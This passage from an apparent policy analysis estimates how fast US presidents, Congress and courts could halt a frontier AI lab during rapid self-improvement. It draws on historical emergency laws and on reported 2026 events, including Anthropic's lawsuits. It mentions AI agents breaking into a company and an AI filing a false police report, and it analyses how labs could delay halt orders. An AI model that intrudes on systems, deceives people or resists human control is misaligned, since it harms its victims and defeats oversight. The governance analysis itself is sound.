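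Negotiations over a federal contract then stalled, partly over the price. On the morning of 27 March, Trump attacked the company on Twitter and threatened to invoke the act against it. That day he signed a memorandum telling his health secretary to use it. Twelve days later, on 8 April, the health department announced a $489 million contract for 30,000 ventilators. The first machines left the factory in Kokomo, Indiana, on 17 April.

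| Step | Days since the threat |
|---|---|
| Threat and presidential memorandum | 0 |
| Contract | 12 |
| First ventilators | 21 |
| Delivery of all 30,000 | About five months |

Three weeks was impressive for a car company, but the order contributed little to that speed. General Motors and Ventec had begun preparing the factory earlier, and on the day of the memorandum they were already planning to ship in April. The government's earlier hesitation also caused a longer delay than the contract did. Health officials had announced the first confirmed US case on 21 January, 66 days before Trump signed the memorandum.

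The case supports the earlier distinction between stopping a lab and running it. The president could issue his instruction within hours, but officials then had to agree on quantities, prices and delivery dates with the company. An order to redirect a lab's computing power to safety research would involve similar negotiations over a much less familiar product.

### What a president could use without a new law

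Export controls are the most recently tested power. They apply more clearly to a model's weights than to its answers, because copying weights to another country is plainly a transfer of technology. A president could therefore use them to stop a lab from moving its best model to a data centre abroad, where American officials would find it harder to reach. But in May 2025 the administration rescinded the rule that listed model weights as a controlled item, so officials would again need to send a letter to each company.

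The bigger limit is that export controls concern foreigners and foreign countries. If an American company trains a model on computers in Texas and lets only Americans use it, nothing has been exported, even on Lutnick's broad reading. He could make the company's work very inconvenient, but he would have to stretch the law further than he did in June to stop it.

The Defense Production Act applies directly to domestic companies. The Cairo Review notes that the Biden administration used it in 2023 to make developers share their safety test results. The act's best-known power, which was used on General Motors, lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'. In principle the government could place such a large priority order for computing that a lab had no chips left for training. The act also lets a president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence.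 In 1951, during the Korean War, officials used their power over materials to ban the production of colour televisions for the public.

That precedent shows that the act can support a halt as well as an order to produce. But the stated reason was to save scarce materials for weapons, so a president who wanted to stop a dangerous experiment would have to argue that a halt also allocates resources for defence. The penalties are small for companies of this size. A person who wilfully disobeys faces at most a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, compared with 20 years and $1 million under the export control law. Congress also has to renew most of the act's powers periodically.

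Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, once the president has declared an emergency, officials can freeze property and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. Orders can take effect on signature. Roosevelt relied on a predecessor of this law when he closed the banks in 1933. But the threat must come largely from outside the United States. An AI that escapes its makers' control in San Francisco doesn't obviously qualify, although one that foreign spies are trying to steal might.

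The law also contains an exception for "informational materials", which Congress added to protect the exchange of publications and ideas. Harvard Law Review considers the law an even weaker basis for an order against Fable 5 than the export controls, partly because a model's answers are arguably informational materials. Officials could point to a lab's foreign investors as a foreign interest, but freezing their shares would not by itself stop a training run.

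A president also has cruder options, such as threatening a company's business, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Another is taking over a lab, but doing so without a statute would invite comparison with Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills, which the Supreme Court struck down.

None of these powers clearly lets a president order an American company to stop training a model on its own computers in the United States. In practice, officials would probably combine several of them with a phone call and hope that the company gave in, as Anthropic did. The administration's own executive order of 2 June avoided compulsion and made early testing voluntary. But that order meaningfully constrained the government for only ten days, and a president can replace an executive order by signing another.

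### Why some orders take hours and others take weeks

Sliney and Lutnick could each act under existing authority. Sliney's was much clearer, but nobody in either case stopped to settle the question of authority. Each reacted to a specific event, Sliney to a third plane hitting a building and Lutnick to a report that somebody had broken a model's safeguards. Both gave instructions that the recipients could carry out at once, because pilots knew how to land and Anthropic knew how to switch off access to a product.

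The order to General Motors had the first two features, authority and a deadly emergency, but not the third. Trump signed it within hours of losing patience. The rest of the delay came from arranging a contract for ventilators and then setting up a production line.

A takeoff inside a lab may lack all three. The authority is weakest for internal research. If the share of research that AI does rises gradually, officials have no obvious day on which to act. Even a willing company would find it hard to obey an order to "stop using AI to improve AI", because its engineers use AI for almost everything, including security and the safety work that officials would want to continue. A cruder order, such as shutting down every computer that runs the newest model, would be easier to follow and check, but officials would need to be much more alarmed to give it.

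Governments could prepare for some of this by drafting the order in advance, deciding which evidence would justify it and agreeing with each lab on what a halt means in its data centres. The settlement with Anthropic includes joint work on rating the severity of jailbreaks, which would help with the next dispute about a released model. Officials still have no agreed severity scale for automated research.

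Three values of R seem reasonable for an executive that acts without new legislation. The shortest is one day, as in June, and applies when a clear incident reveals the danger and the government wants something simple. The middle value is three weeks. General Motors' contract came three weeks after Trump first invoked the Defense Production Act for medical supplies, and an order to halt internal training would need comparable work on its terms. The longest is ten weeks, roughly the time between the limited release of Mythos Preview and the order against its successors, and applies when officials know about the danger but hesitate to give up a useful model.

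The one-day figure has the best evidence, but that evidence concerns a product on sale. For research a lab keeps private, three weeks is the better guess, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. A lab would gain something even from the shorter delays. At the pace of the median takeoff, its software would double almost twice in three weeks. In ten weeks it would double nearly seven times, which is most of a year's progress at the recent pace.

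## Estimating how fast a legislature can grant new powers

Existing laws don't give the president clear power to halt training, but Congress could grant it. A major law often takes a year or more to pass, which would be too slow for a short takeoff, but legislatures have passed sweeping laws in a single day.

The time politicians take to notice a problem before they legislate belongs mostly to the notice lag, N. Drafting a law, finding a majority for it and putting it into effect add to the reaction time, R.

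### Closing the banks first and voting later

American banks had been failing for three years when Michigan's governor closed every bank in his state on 14 February 1933. The panic spread, and Franklin Roosevelt, who became president on 4 March, closed all the country's banks on 6 March under an old wartime law. He also called Congress back for a special session starting on 9 March.

According to HeinOnline's *A New Deal on Banking Reform* (2023), Roosevelt corrected the draft of the Emergency Banking Act until noon, which left no time to print copies, so nobody in Congress read it. The House passed it at about 4pm. According to Financial History (2023), the Senate passed it by 7:30pm with a vote of 73 to 7, and Roosevelt signed it at 8:30pm. Banks began to reopen four days later.

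Drafting went quickly because government lawyers had already worked on emergency measures under the previous president, Herbert Hoover. Congress also had less to decide because the banks had already been shut for three days, and one part of the act approved the closure retroactively. If a government acts first on doubtful authority, as in June 2026, its legislature could also remove the doubt retroactively. The vote would then add nothing to R, provided the company obeyed in the meantime.

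### A Saturday sitting for a steelworks

The British Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act on Saturday 12 April 2025. Sixteen days earlier British Steel, owned by the Chinese company Jingye, had announced that it might close its two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in the country. Ministers came to believe that the owner was letting the raw materials run out. A blast furnace that cools down may never work again, so they had to act before that happened. On Friday the prime minister, Keir Starmer, recalled Parliament from its Easter break. The House of Commons met at 11 the next morning, and the bill became law that day.

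Of the emergency laws discussed here, this act is the closest to what a government would want to use against a lab. It allows a minister to tell a steel company how to use its plant. If the company refuses, officials can enter by force and run the plant themselves, and the people responsible for the refusal risk two years in prison. A bill about AI labs could copy much of that wording. But the officials at Scunthorpe had an easier task, because they and the workers both wanted the furnaces to keep running as before.

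### A bank rescue that failed its first vote

The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008. Three days later the treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, and the head of the Federal Reserve, Ben Bernanke, told congressional leaders that the financial system might collapse too. On 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal to spend $700 billion buying banks' bad assets.

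President George W. Bush, the leaders of both parties in Congress and both candidates to succeed him supported a revised version. The House rejected it on 29 September, 228 to 205, five weeks before an election. Many members had heard from furious voters. American share prices fell by almost 9% that day. The Senate passed a longer bill on 1 October, the House accepted it on 3 October, 263 to 171, and Bush signed it within hours.

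Congress took 13 days to pass the law, although Treasury staff had sketched a rescue plan in April. Officials then decided to buy shares in the banks instead of bad assets. They made the first investments on 28 October, so putting the law into effect took almost twice as long as passing it.

### Laws that took a year or more

Most members of Congress learned about the atomic bomb when the public did, on 6 August 1945. War Department lawyers had already drafted a bill to control the technology, and its supporters introduced it on 3 October. Scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against the bill because they thought it gave the army too much influence and threatened researchers with harsh penalties for breaking secrecy. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill on 20 December that put civilians in charge. The Senate passed it in June 1946 and the House in July, and Harry Truman signed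 the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August, 360 days after Hiroshima. The new commission took over from the army on 1 January 1947.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government ownership of all material that could fuel a bomb and of nearly all the plants that could make it. Congress can therefore take a whole technology into public ownership. The year it spent arguing over the act did little harm only because the army already held the bombs, and would have been far more dangerous if private companies had owned them.

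The European Union's AI Act took even longer. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, set out its plans in February 2020 and proposed the act on 21 April 2021. The member states agreed their position in December 2022, a few days after ChatGPT came out, and the European Parliament agreed its own in June 2023. Negotiators then had to reconcile the two positions, partly by adding rules for general-purpose models that the original proposal lacked. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after the proposal.

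Most of the EU's AI Act did not yet apply when it entered into force. The Commission's power to make a developer restrict or recall a general-purpose model began on 2 August 2026, more than five years after the Act was proposed. That power concerns models on the market, so it would not obviously stop a lab from training a new one.

| Law | Seeing the problem | Drafting | Finding a majority | Putting it into effect |
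|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks, 1933 | Three weeks of acute panic | Days, using earlier work | Hours | Four days until banks reopened |
| British steel, 2025 | About two weeks, overlapping with drafting | Two weeks at most | One day | Same day |
| US bank rescue, 2008 | Three days after Lehman's collapse | Two days, after a sketch in April | 13 days | 25 days |
| US atomic energy, 1946 | Immediate for the public | Four and a half months to a workable bill | Seven months | Five months |
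| EU AI Act | Gradual | 14 months | 37 months | Eight months for the first bans, 26 for the power to recall a model |

### What the fast laws had in common

One explanation is that legislatures act quickly when there is a visible emergency, a draft is ready and the leaders agree. This fits 1933 and 2025 well, and it fits the AI Act, which had no emergency behind it. The atomic bomb was highly visible, and the War Department had a draft ready before most politicians knew there was a problem, but Congress did not agree on who should hold the power.

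The bank rescue is harder to explain this way, because it lost its first vote despite an emergency, a drafted bill and united leaders. American party leaders can't make their members follow them, especially just before an election, whereas Starmer's government could count on its majority of more than 150.

The missing factor may be a deadline that everyone can see. Depositors couldn't live without banks for long, the furnaces would cool within weeks, and share prices fell on the afternoon of the failed vote. No comparable problem was getting worse each day while Congress debated atomic energy. In a takeoff, the situation would get worse each day, but mostly inside one company's computers, so members of Congress would have to rely on experts to tell them the deadline, and some experts would disagree.

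### Emergencies that produced no law

Studying only emergency laws overstates how often emergencies lead to legislation, because it leaves out the emergencies after which no law passed. After a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, a Senate bill on background checks for gun buyers got 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed. Congress did pass a gun safety law in June 2022, which was 32 days after another school massacre, in Uvalde, Texas, but nine and a half years after Sandy Hook.

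*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) cites the 2022 law and two others as evidence that the parties now cooperate mainly after crises. Senator Mark Warner similarly said that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment" (quoted in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc, 2026).

Several events in 2026 could have been such a moment for AI. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company. In September, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about existential risk, and Stanciuc reports that Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all backed a slowdown. Congress had still not passed a law in response by early December, more than four and a half months after the break-in, which is longer than an entire four-month takeoff.

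The three fast laws are also unrepresentative because they all tried to keep businesses going, whereas a law to halt a leading lab would stop a company whose investors expect enormous profits. This is less of an obstacle than it once was, because the executives themselves have called for restraint. But they asked to slow down together, and a halt might apply to only one of their companies.

### Congress at the end of 2026

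On 10 September senators from both parties seemed close to a deal on an AI safety bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected them to introduce it as early as the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The Republican negotiator, Ted Cruz, said he was frustrated that any committee action would have to wait until after the November election.

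The House was no closer to acting. Its committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The speaker, Mike Johnson, let members leave for a six-week recess without acting. A recess need not prevent a vote, since Roosevelt and Starmer both recalled their legislatures from one, but a leader has to want the vote. Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Donald Trump called the danger a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Senate Republican leader John Thune disagreed, telling Kight, Nichols and Santaliz in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (2026) that guardrails for the most advanced models made sense to him.

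The election gave Democrats control of Congress from January 2027, and they argue that the speed of AI development demands action, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats are still debating how to set rules quickly, with a special committee as one suggestion. Bills still pending from the old Congress lapse in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

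The new Democratic majority will still need 60 votes for most bills in the Senate, and then Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Congress may agree on a bill and still be unable to enact it.

### Which bills could stop a lab

| Proposal | Stage reached in 2026 | Effect on a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Lieu–Moran "kill switch" bill | Introduced in July | Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model |
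| SAFE AI Act | Outline published in November | Emergency power to stop dangerous models |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Unveiled in September | Ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Introduced, awaiting a vote | Energy Department would test advanced AI |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July | Audits, incident reports and risk assessments |
| Kennedy bill | Announced in September | Developers must build in a way to shut systems down |
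| Blackburn's draft | Discussion draft in March | Energy Department would study nationalization |

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft has attracted attention because it mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence. Her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents it as a way to replace a patchwork of state laws with one national rulebook. Nationalization is a small part of the draft. *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), a hostile review from the technology think tank FAI, puts the draft at nearly 300 pages and says it tells the Energy Department to study nationalization. The Cairo Review interprets the phrase as an early sign of contingency planning. A study wouldn't give anyone the power to take over a lab, but it could leave Congress with a text to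 pass in a crisis, roughly as Hoover's lawyers did for Roosevelt.

The FRONTIER Act has support in both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists audits and reporting duties among the bill's requirements but mentions no power to order a shutdown. The bill would help officials notice a dangerous advance, but it would also override state laws on AI development for three years, possibly including those that now require labs to report on internal use.

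A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran comes closest to letting officials order a shutdown in an emergency. It would fine a company that ignored such an order up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Over a four-month takeoff, the fines could reach about $2.4 billion, which a company on the verge of superintelligence might decide to pay.

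Their bill's main example of an emergency is a loss of control. A lab that secured the outcome would, by definition, still control its AI, so officials might have no grounds to stop it until something went wrong. The SAFE AI Act could have the same gap. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an emergency power for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", and a lab with an obedient AI would deny that it posed one. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects to kill-switch proposals in general because they leave unclear who gives the order, what it switches off and when it is justified.

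Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the development of superintelligence, however well the lab controlled its AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the ban also covers AI that shows warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people or modify its own functions. Advanced development would stop until a new federal department had written safety rules, so any delay in setting up the department would prolong the halt.

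Delay would have the opposite effect under the Lieu–Moran bill. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, would first have to decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. In March 2022 Congress told CISA to write rules on reporting cyberattacks, and it still had not finished them at the end of 2025, more than three and a half years later. If officials had to wait for similar rules before they could order a shutdown, a lab could complete an 18-month middle takeoff while they waited.

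The proposals also disagree about who should be in charge. Lieu and Moran choose Homeland Security, Hawley and Blumenthal the Energy Department, and Sanders and Casar a new department. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants the Commerce Department in charge so that the work happens in public rather than inside the national security apparatus. Congress spent most of a year on a similar dispute after Hiroshima.

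### Two weeks or several years

A prepared legislature could grant a power to halt a lab in one day to two weeks. Being prepared means that the text is already written, the leaders agree on it, their members are willing to follow, and the law can take effect at once without further rules. The lower figure comes from the 1933 and 2025 cases, and the higher one from the 2008 case.

Judging by the Atomic Energy Act and the AI Act, an unprepared legislature would need one to three years to pass a law granting a new power, and perhaps five before officials could use it. Both estimates assume that a law eventually passes, so they are too optimistic for any legislature that might never agree on one.

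Congress in December 2026 is closer to the unprepared case. It has several bills but hasn't agreed on one, and President Trump has dismissed the problem. A disaster might still produce a law in about a month, as the Uvalde shooting did. Unless there is a disaster or Trump changes his mind, a new power might have to wait for the next president in January 2029, more than two years away.

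## Estimating how far courts would delay either side

Without a new law, a president who wants to halt a lab has to interpret an existing one broadly, and the lab can sue. If a judge blocks the order, the reaction time, R, gets longer, because R ends only when the lab obeys. Courts can also order a lab to stop at the request of somebody outside government, which would delay the lab rather than the government.

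### Orders a judge can give early

Federal judges can intervene long before they decide who is right. A temporary restraining order keeps things as they are, and a judge can sign one within hours without hearing from the other side. An order issued that way lasts at most 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it only once, for another 14.

A preliminary injunction can last until the case ends, so the judge wants written arguments from both sides and usually holds a hearing. The party asking for it has to show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm (harm that money can't fix later), and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favor it. A stay suspends an order while a court reviews it. The order can come from an agency or a lower court, so either side may need a stay.

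| Ruling | How long it lasts | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Up to 14 days without hearing the other side, renewable once | Hours to days |
| Preliminary injunction | Until the case ends | Two weeks to a few months |
| Stay | Until the reviewing court decides | A day to a month |
| Decision on appeal | Until a higher court changes it | Most of a year, or several months if the court hurries |

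If a lab needs six more months and the courts take a year, the final ruling will come too late to matter, and the result will depend on whether the lab's computers keep running in the meantime. A government order normally takes effect when an official issues it and stays in effect until a judge suspends it, so delay helps the government once it has acted. When a private group sues a lab, delay helps the lab, because it can keep working until a judge orders it to stop.

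### Eight weeks in the steel mills

At 10:30pm on 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman announced that the government was taking over much of the American steel industry. Steelworkers were due to strike at 12:01am, and Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the supply of weapons, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounts in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

The government could seize the industry in 90 minutes because it left the same people running it. Little changed inside the 88 mills, according to a history from the Robert H. Jackson Center. The commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, sent the companies telegrams saying he would take possession at midnight. He told them to carry on as normal and kept their presidents on as "operating managers".

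The companies asked for a temporary restraining order the next day, and a judge refused. They then went before another federal judge, David Pine. According to the ABA Journal article *April 8, 1952*, government lawyers told him that in a national crisis the president has unlimited power, including the power to decide what counts as a crisis. On 29 April Pine ordered the government to return the mills.

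The government appealed, and on 30 April the appeals court suspended Pine's order by a one-vote margin. The companies' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (1952) dates the formal judgment to the same day, so the injunction was in force for a day at most. On 3 May the Supreme Court took the case without waiting for the appeals court to rule. It left the mills under government control but barred Sawyer from changing the workers' wages. One justice objected to the haste, partly because a slower appeal would have given both sides time to reconsider their positions.

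On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. He gave the mills back, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

The companies won in Pine's court after 21 days but waited another 34 to get their mills back. For almost all of those 55 days, the government controlled an industry it had no legal right to control. A lab that stopped work for 55 days at the start of the median takeoff would miss about five doublings of its software. If its rivals kept working, it would also lose most or all of a lead of one to three months.

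### Seizing a lab with and without a statute

Six justices agreed that Truman had exceeded his authority, but they gave different reasons. Judges now rely most on Robert Jackson's opinion, which sorted presidential acts by whether Congress had authorized them, opposed them or done neither.

| Position of Congress | President's power | Example involving a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Congress has authorised the act | At its greatest | Seizure under a law like Britain's 2025 steel act |
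| Congress has neither authorised nor refused it | Uncertain, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" | Seizure of a new kind of company that no law mentions |
| Congress has opposed it, openly or by implication | At its "lowest ebb" | Seizure after Congress has rejected that power |

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group. Congress had considered letting the government seize plants when it wrote a law on labour disputes in 1947, and decided against it. Congress had given presidents other ways to handle a strike, and Truman did not use them.

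If Congress passed a law authorizing the government to seize a lab, the company would find it hard to stop the seizure in court. It could claim compensation, perhaps an enormous sum, but a court can award money years later without returning the lab. It could also argue that the law violated its right to a fair procedure or to free speech, but a judge would hesitate to suspend an act of Congress on those grounds in an emergency.

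If no statute authorized the seizure, the government's lawyers would argue that Congress has never decided who should control superhuman AI, which would put the seizure in the twilight zone. The lab's lawyers could answer that the Defense Production Act once let presidents requisition property, a power Congress allowed to expire in 1953. The lab's argument seems stronger, though Congress did not have AI in mind in 1953.

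A failed bill could weaken the president's legal position. If Congress voted down a bill letting the president shut down labs, a court might treat a later shutdown much as Jackson treated the steel seizure. Supporters of such a bill therefore take a risk when they force a vote they expect to lose.

A president who only wants to halt a lab would probably cite an existing law, such as export controls, and claim that Congress had already authorised the order. The dispute would then be over whether that law covers the order. Lawsuits based on *Youngstown* are also harder to win when the government is acting as a customer. In 2026 Anthropic argued that Trump had no authority to order every federal agency to stop using its technology. The judge rejected that claim but ruled for the company on most of its others.

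### Anthropic against the Pentagon

That lawsuit began with a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

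On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. Formal notice followed on 4 March and relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It challenged the designation made under one statute, along with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, before a federal trial judge in San Francisco. The other statute, a 2018 law on the security of government purchases, gives a company 60 days to take its case directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

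| Date | Days since Anthropic sued | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 0 | Anthropic sues in both courts |
| 26 March | 17 | San Francisco judge grants a preliminary injunction |
| 2 April | 24 | The injunction takes effect |
| 8 April | 30 | D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | 171 | San Francisco judge rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | 200 | D.C. Circuit rules for the government |
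| 13 October | 218 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |
| 20 November | 256 | The court has still not decided whether to rehear it |

Most of these dates come from two Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse case records, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* for the Washington case and *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* for the San Francisco case.

### What stayed in force during the lawsuits

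Anthropic asked the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, for a temporary restraining order on the day it sued. She held a conference with the lawyers the next day but did not rule until day 17, when she issued a preliminary injunction. She delayed its effect for seven days so that the government could seek an emergency stay. The government appealed but did not ask for a stay.

Lin's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) blocked Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under one of the two statutes. It left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, provided it did so lawfully.

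The injunction took effect 34 days after the announcements, which had already done damage by then. Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a business partner that had replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 corporate customers had told Anthropic they were worried about dealing with it.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's request for a stay. The judges accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm and that its case raised difficult questions, but they decided that a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company did not justify interfering with the military during a war. They put the case on a fast schedule instead, with a hearing on 19 May, but ruled 129 days after the hearing, and Anthropic had no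 interim protection from the court in the meantime.

The Pentagon ordered its staff on 6 March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That deadline fell on 2 September, more than three weeks before the court ruled, so even a win for Anthropic would have come after Claude was due to be removed.

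### Why the judges disagreed

Lin accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security, but she found little to defer to. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. They had dropped their main technical argument, that Anthropic could secretly access its models inside military systems, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had shown no urgency that would excuse acting before the company could respond.

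The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. At the May hearing, both judges in the majority had commented on how unpredictable AI is, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. "This is a fundamental black box," Neomi Rao said. The dissenter, Karen Henderson, called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach.

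Lin reasoned that opacity could not justify singling out one company, because all models are opaque. Rao saw that shared opacity as a reason to let the military decide. By Rao's reasoning, a lab in a takeoff would have an especially weak case, because its newest model would be harder to understand than any before it.

The ruling may not last. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. But a reversal in 2027 would come about a year after the designation.

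A company can also win in court and remain designated. Lin's August order lists earlier cases in which the D.C. Circuit sent a designation back to officials without cancelling it, even though it found they had followed the wrong procedure. One concerned Hesai, a Chinese maker of sensors for cars. The drone maker DJI sued in October 2024 over its place on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. In August 2026 the court, in an opinion by Judge Garcia (2026), agreed with DJI on some points and sent the case back for further proceedings, so DJI still had no final answer after 22 months.

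### A lawsuit to stop the labs

Courts could also act when the president and Congress will not. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in California state court in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The day after the filing, no court had ruled and no company had filed a response (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

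An injunction against all five labs would give a careful lab the joint pause that it can't arrange alone. The main American labs would stay in the same order, although Chinese labs would gain on all of them.

The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful and unfair business practices. The practices they object to include letting AI systems improve themselves and developing superintelligence. The groups need a preliminary injunction to stop the companies before a trial. California judges consider both how likely the plaintiffs are to win and the harm each side would suffer while waiting for trial, and a very strong showing on one can partly make up for weakness on the other.

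The plaintiffs' strongest argument is about harm. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes OpenAI's agents breaking into another company in July and a false report that an AI sent to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes the companies' own warnings. Amodei has put the chance of AI going very badly at about 25%. Two days before the lawsuit, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover, which strongly supports a claim of irreparable harm.

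They are weaker on the law. To show that a practice is unlawful under this statute, they have to show that it violates some other law, and no law in force bans AI that improves itself. They can argue that the practice is unfair instead, but a judge would be reluctant to halt an industry based on a word as vague as "unfair" while Congress is debating the same question. Private plaintiffs must also have lost money or property because of the practice. California's highest court held in 2023 that an organisation can count staff time spent fighting a practice as such a loss, which should help these groups.

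The bond may be a bigger obstacle. A plaintiff who gets a preliminary injunction in California usually has to post a bond to cover the other side's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. Judge Lin set Anthropic's bond at $100 because her order cost the government almost nothing. Five leading AI companies would ask for billions, which a nonprofit could not pay.

California normally requires 16 court days' notice before a hearing on an injunction, a little more than three weeks, so a ruling within one to three months would be quick. The companies could add several weeks by trying to move the case to federal court. They would also appeal, and in California an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that orders someone to act, but not one that only forbids something. The companies would argue that shutting down a training run is an action, and the groups would reply that they only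 want the companies to stop.

A judge would also know little about what is happening inside the labs. The plaintiffs built their complaint from press reports and public statements, and a court order for internal documents would take months to produce results. For now the lawsuit is unlikely to stop anyone. A disaster would change that, because a judge could then sign a temporary order the same day.

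### Whether a lawsuit could give a lab enough time

Lin's injunction is the best evidence that courts could protect a lab long enough for it to secure the outcome. It took effect 24 days after Anthropic sued, and by late October, nearly seven months later, no higher court had lifted its restrictions on the government. A four-month takeoff followed by a three-month conversion would take about as long. A lab with the same protection against an order to stop training might therefore finish while the case was still in court.

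It probably wouldn't get that protection. The government could tolerate Lin's order because it remained free to stop using Claude, and it did not ask for an emergency stay. A government that feared a lab's AI would ask for one immediately. In 1952 the government got a stay within a day, although the Supreme Court later ruled against it.

The balance of harm would also be much worse for the lab. In April the D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the military's wish to change suppliers than to losses that might reach billions of dollars. An official asking the same judges to keep a dangerous AI switched off would have a stronger argument, and could quote the lab's own executives in support.

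A lab has the best chance of delaying the government in court when officials act carelessly or vindictively. Anthropic won in San Francisco largely because Trump and Hegseth had insulted it in public and because their technical case failed. If officials had described a specific danger and given the company a chance to answer, Judge Lin would have had much less reason to block them. A lab also has to sue quickly, even when the order is badly justified. The first lawsuit over the June 2026 export-control directive came only a week before the government lifted the restrictions.

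In the most likely case, courts would add nothing to R. The lab would stop the research, sue, and wait to resume while judges considered the case. If a judge blocked the order before the lab had to stop, and a higher court took as long to rule on a stay as the D.C. Circuit took to rule on Anthropic's request, the lab would gain about four weeks. If the injunction survived on appeal, the lab could gain seven months or more. That is possible, but it requires a judge to let a lab continue research that the government has called too dangerous, and a higher court to agree.

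The prospect of a lawsuit might slow the government more than the lawsuit itself would. Officials who have read Lin's criticism of the four-page memo may want several weeks to gather evidence and hear the lab's reply before they sign anything. Those weeks would add to R even if the lab never went to court.

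## Checking whether an order would be carried out

A lab that fails to get an order blocked in court might still disobey it. Anthropic complied with one within hours in June 2026, but it was only giving up sales of two products. A lab that expects to reach superintelligence in a few months would have much more to lose by stopping. If the lab refuses, officials have to rely on whoever else controls its chips, electricity, money and staff.

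### Who could switch off the machines

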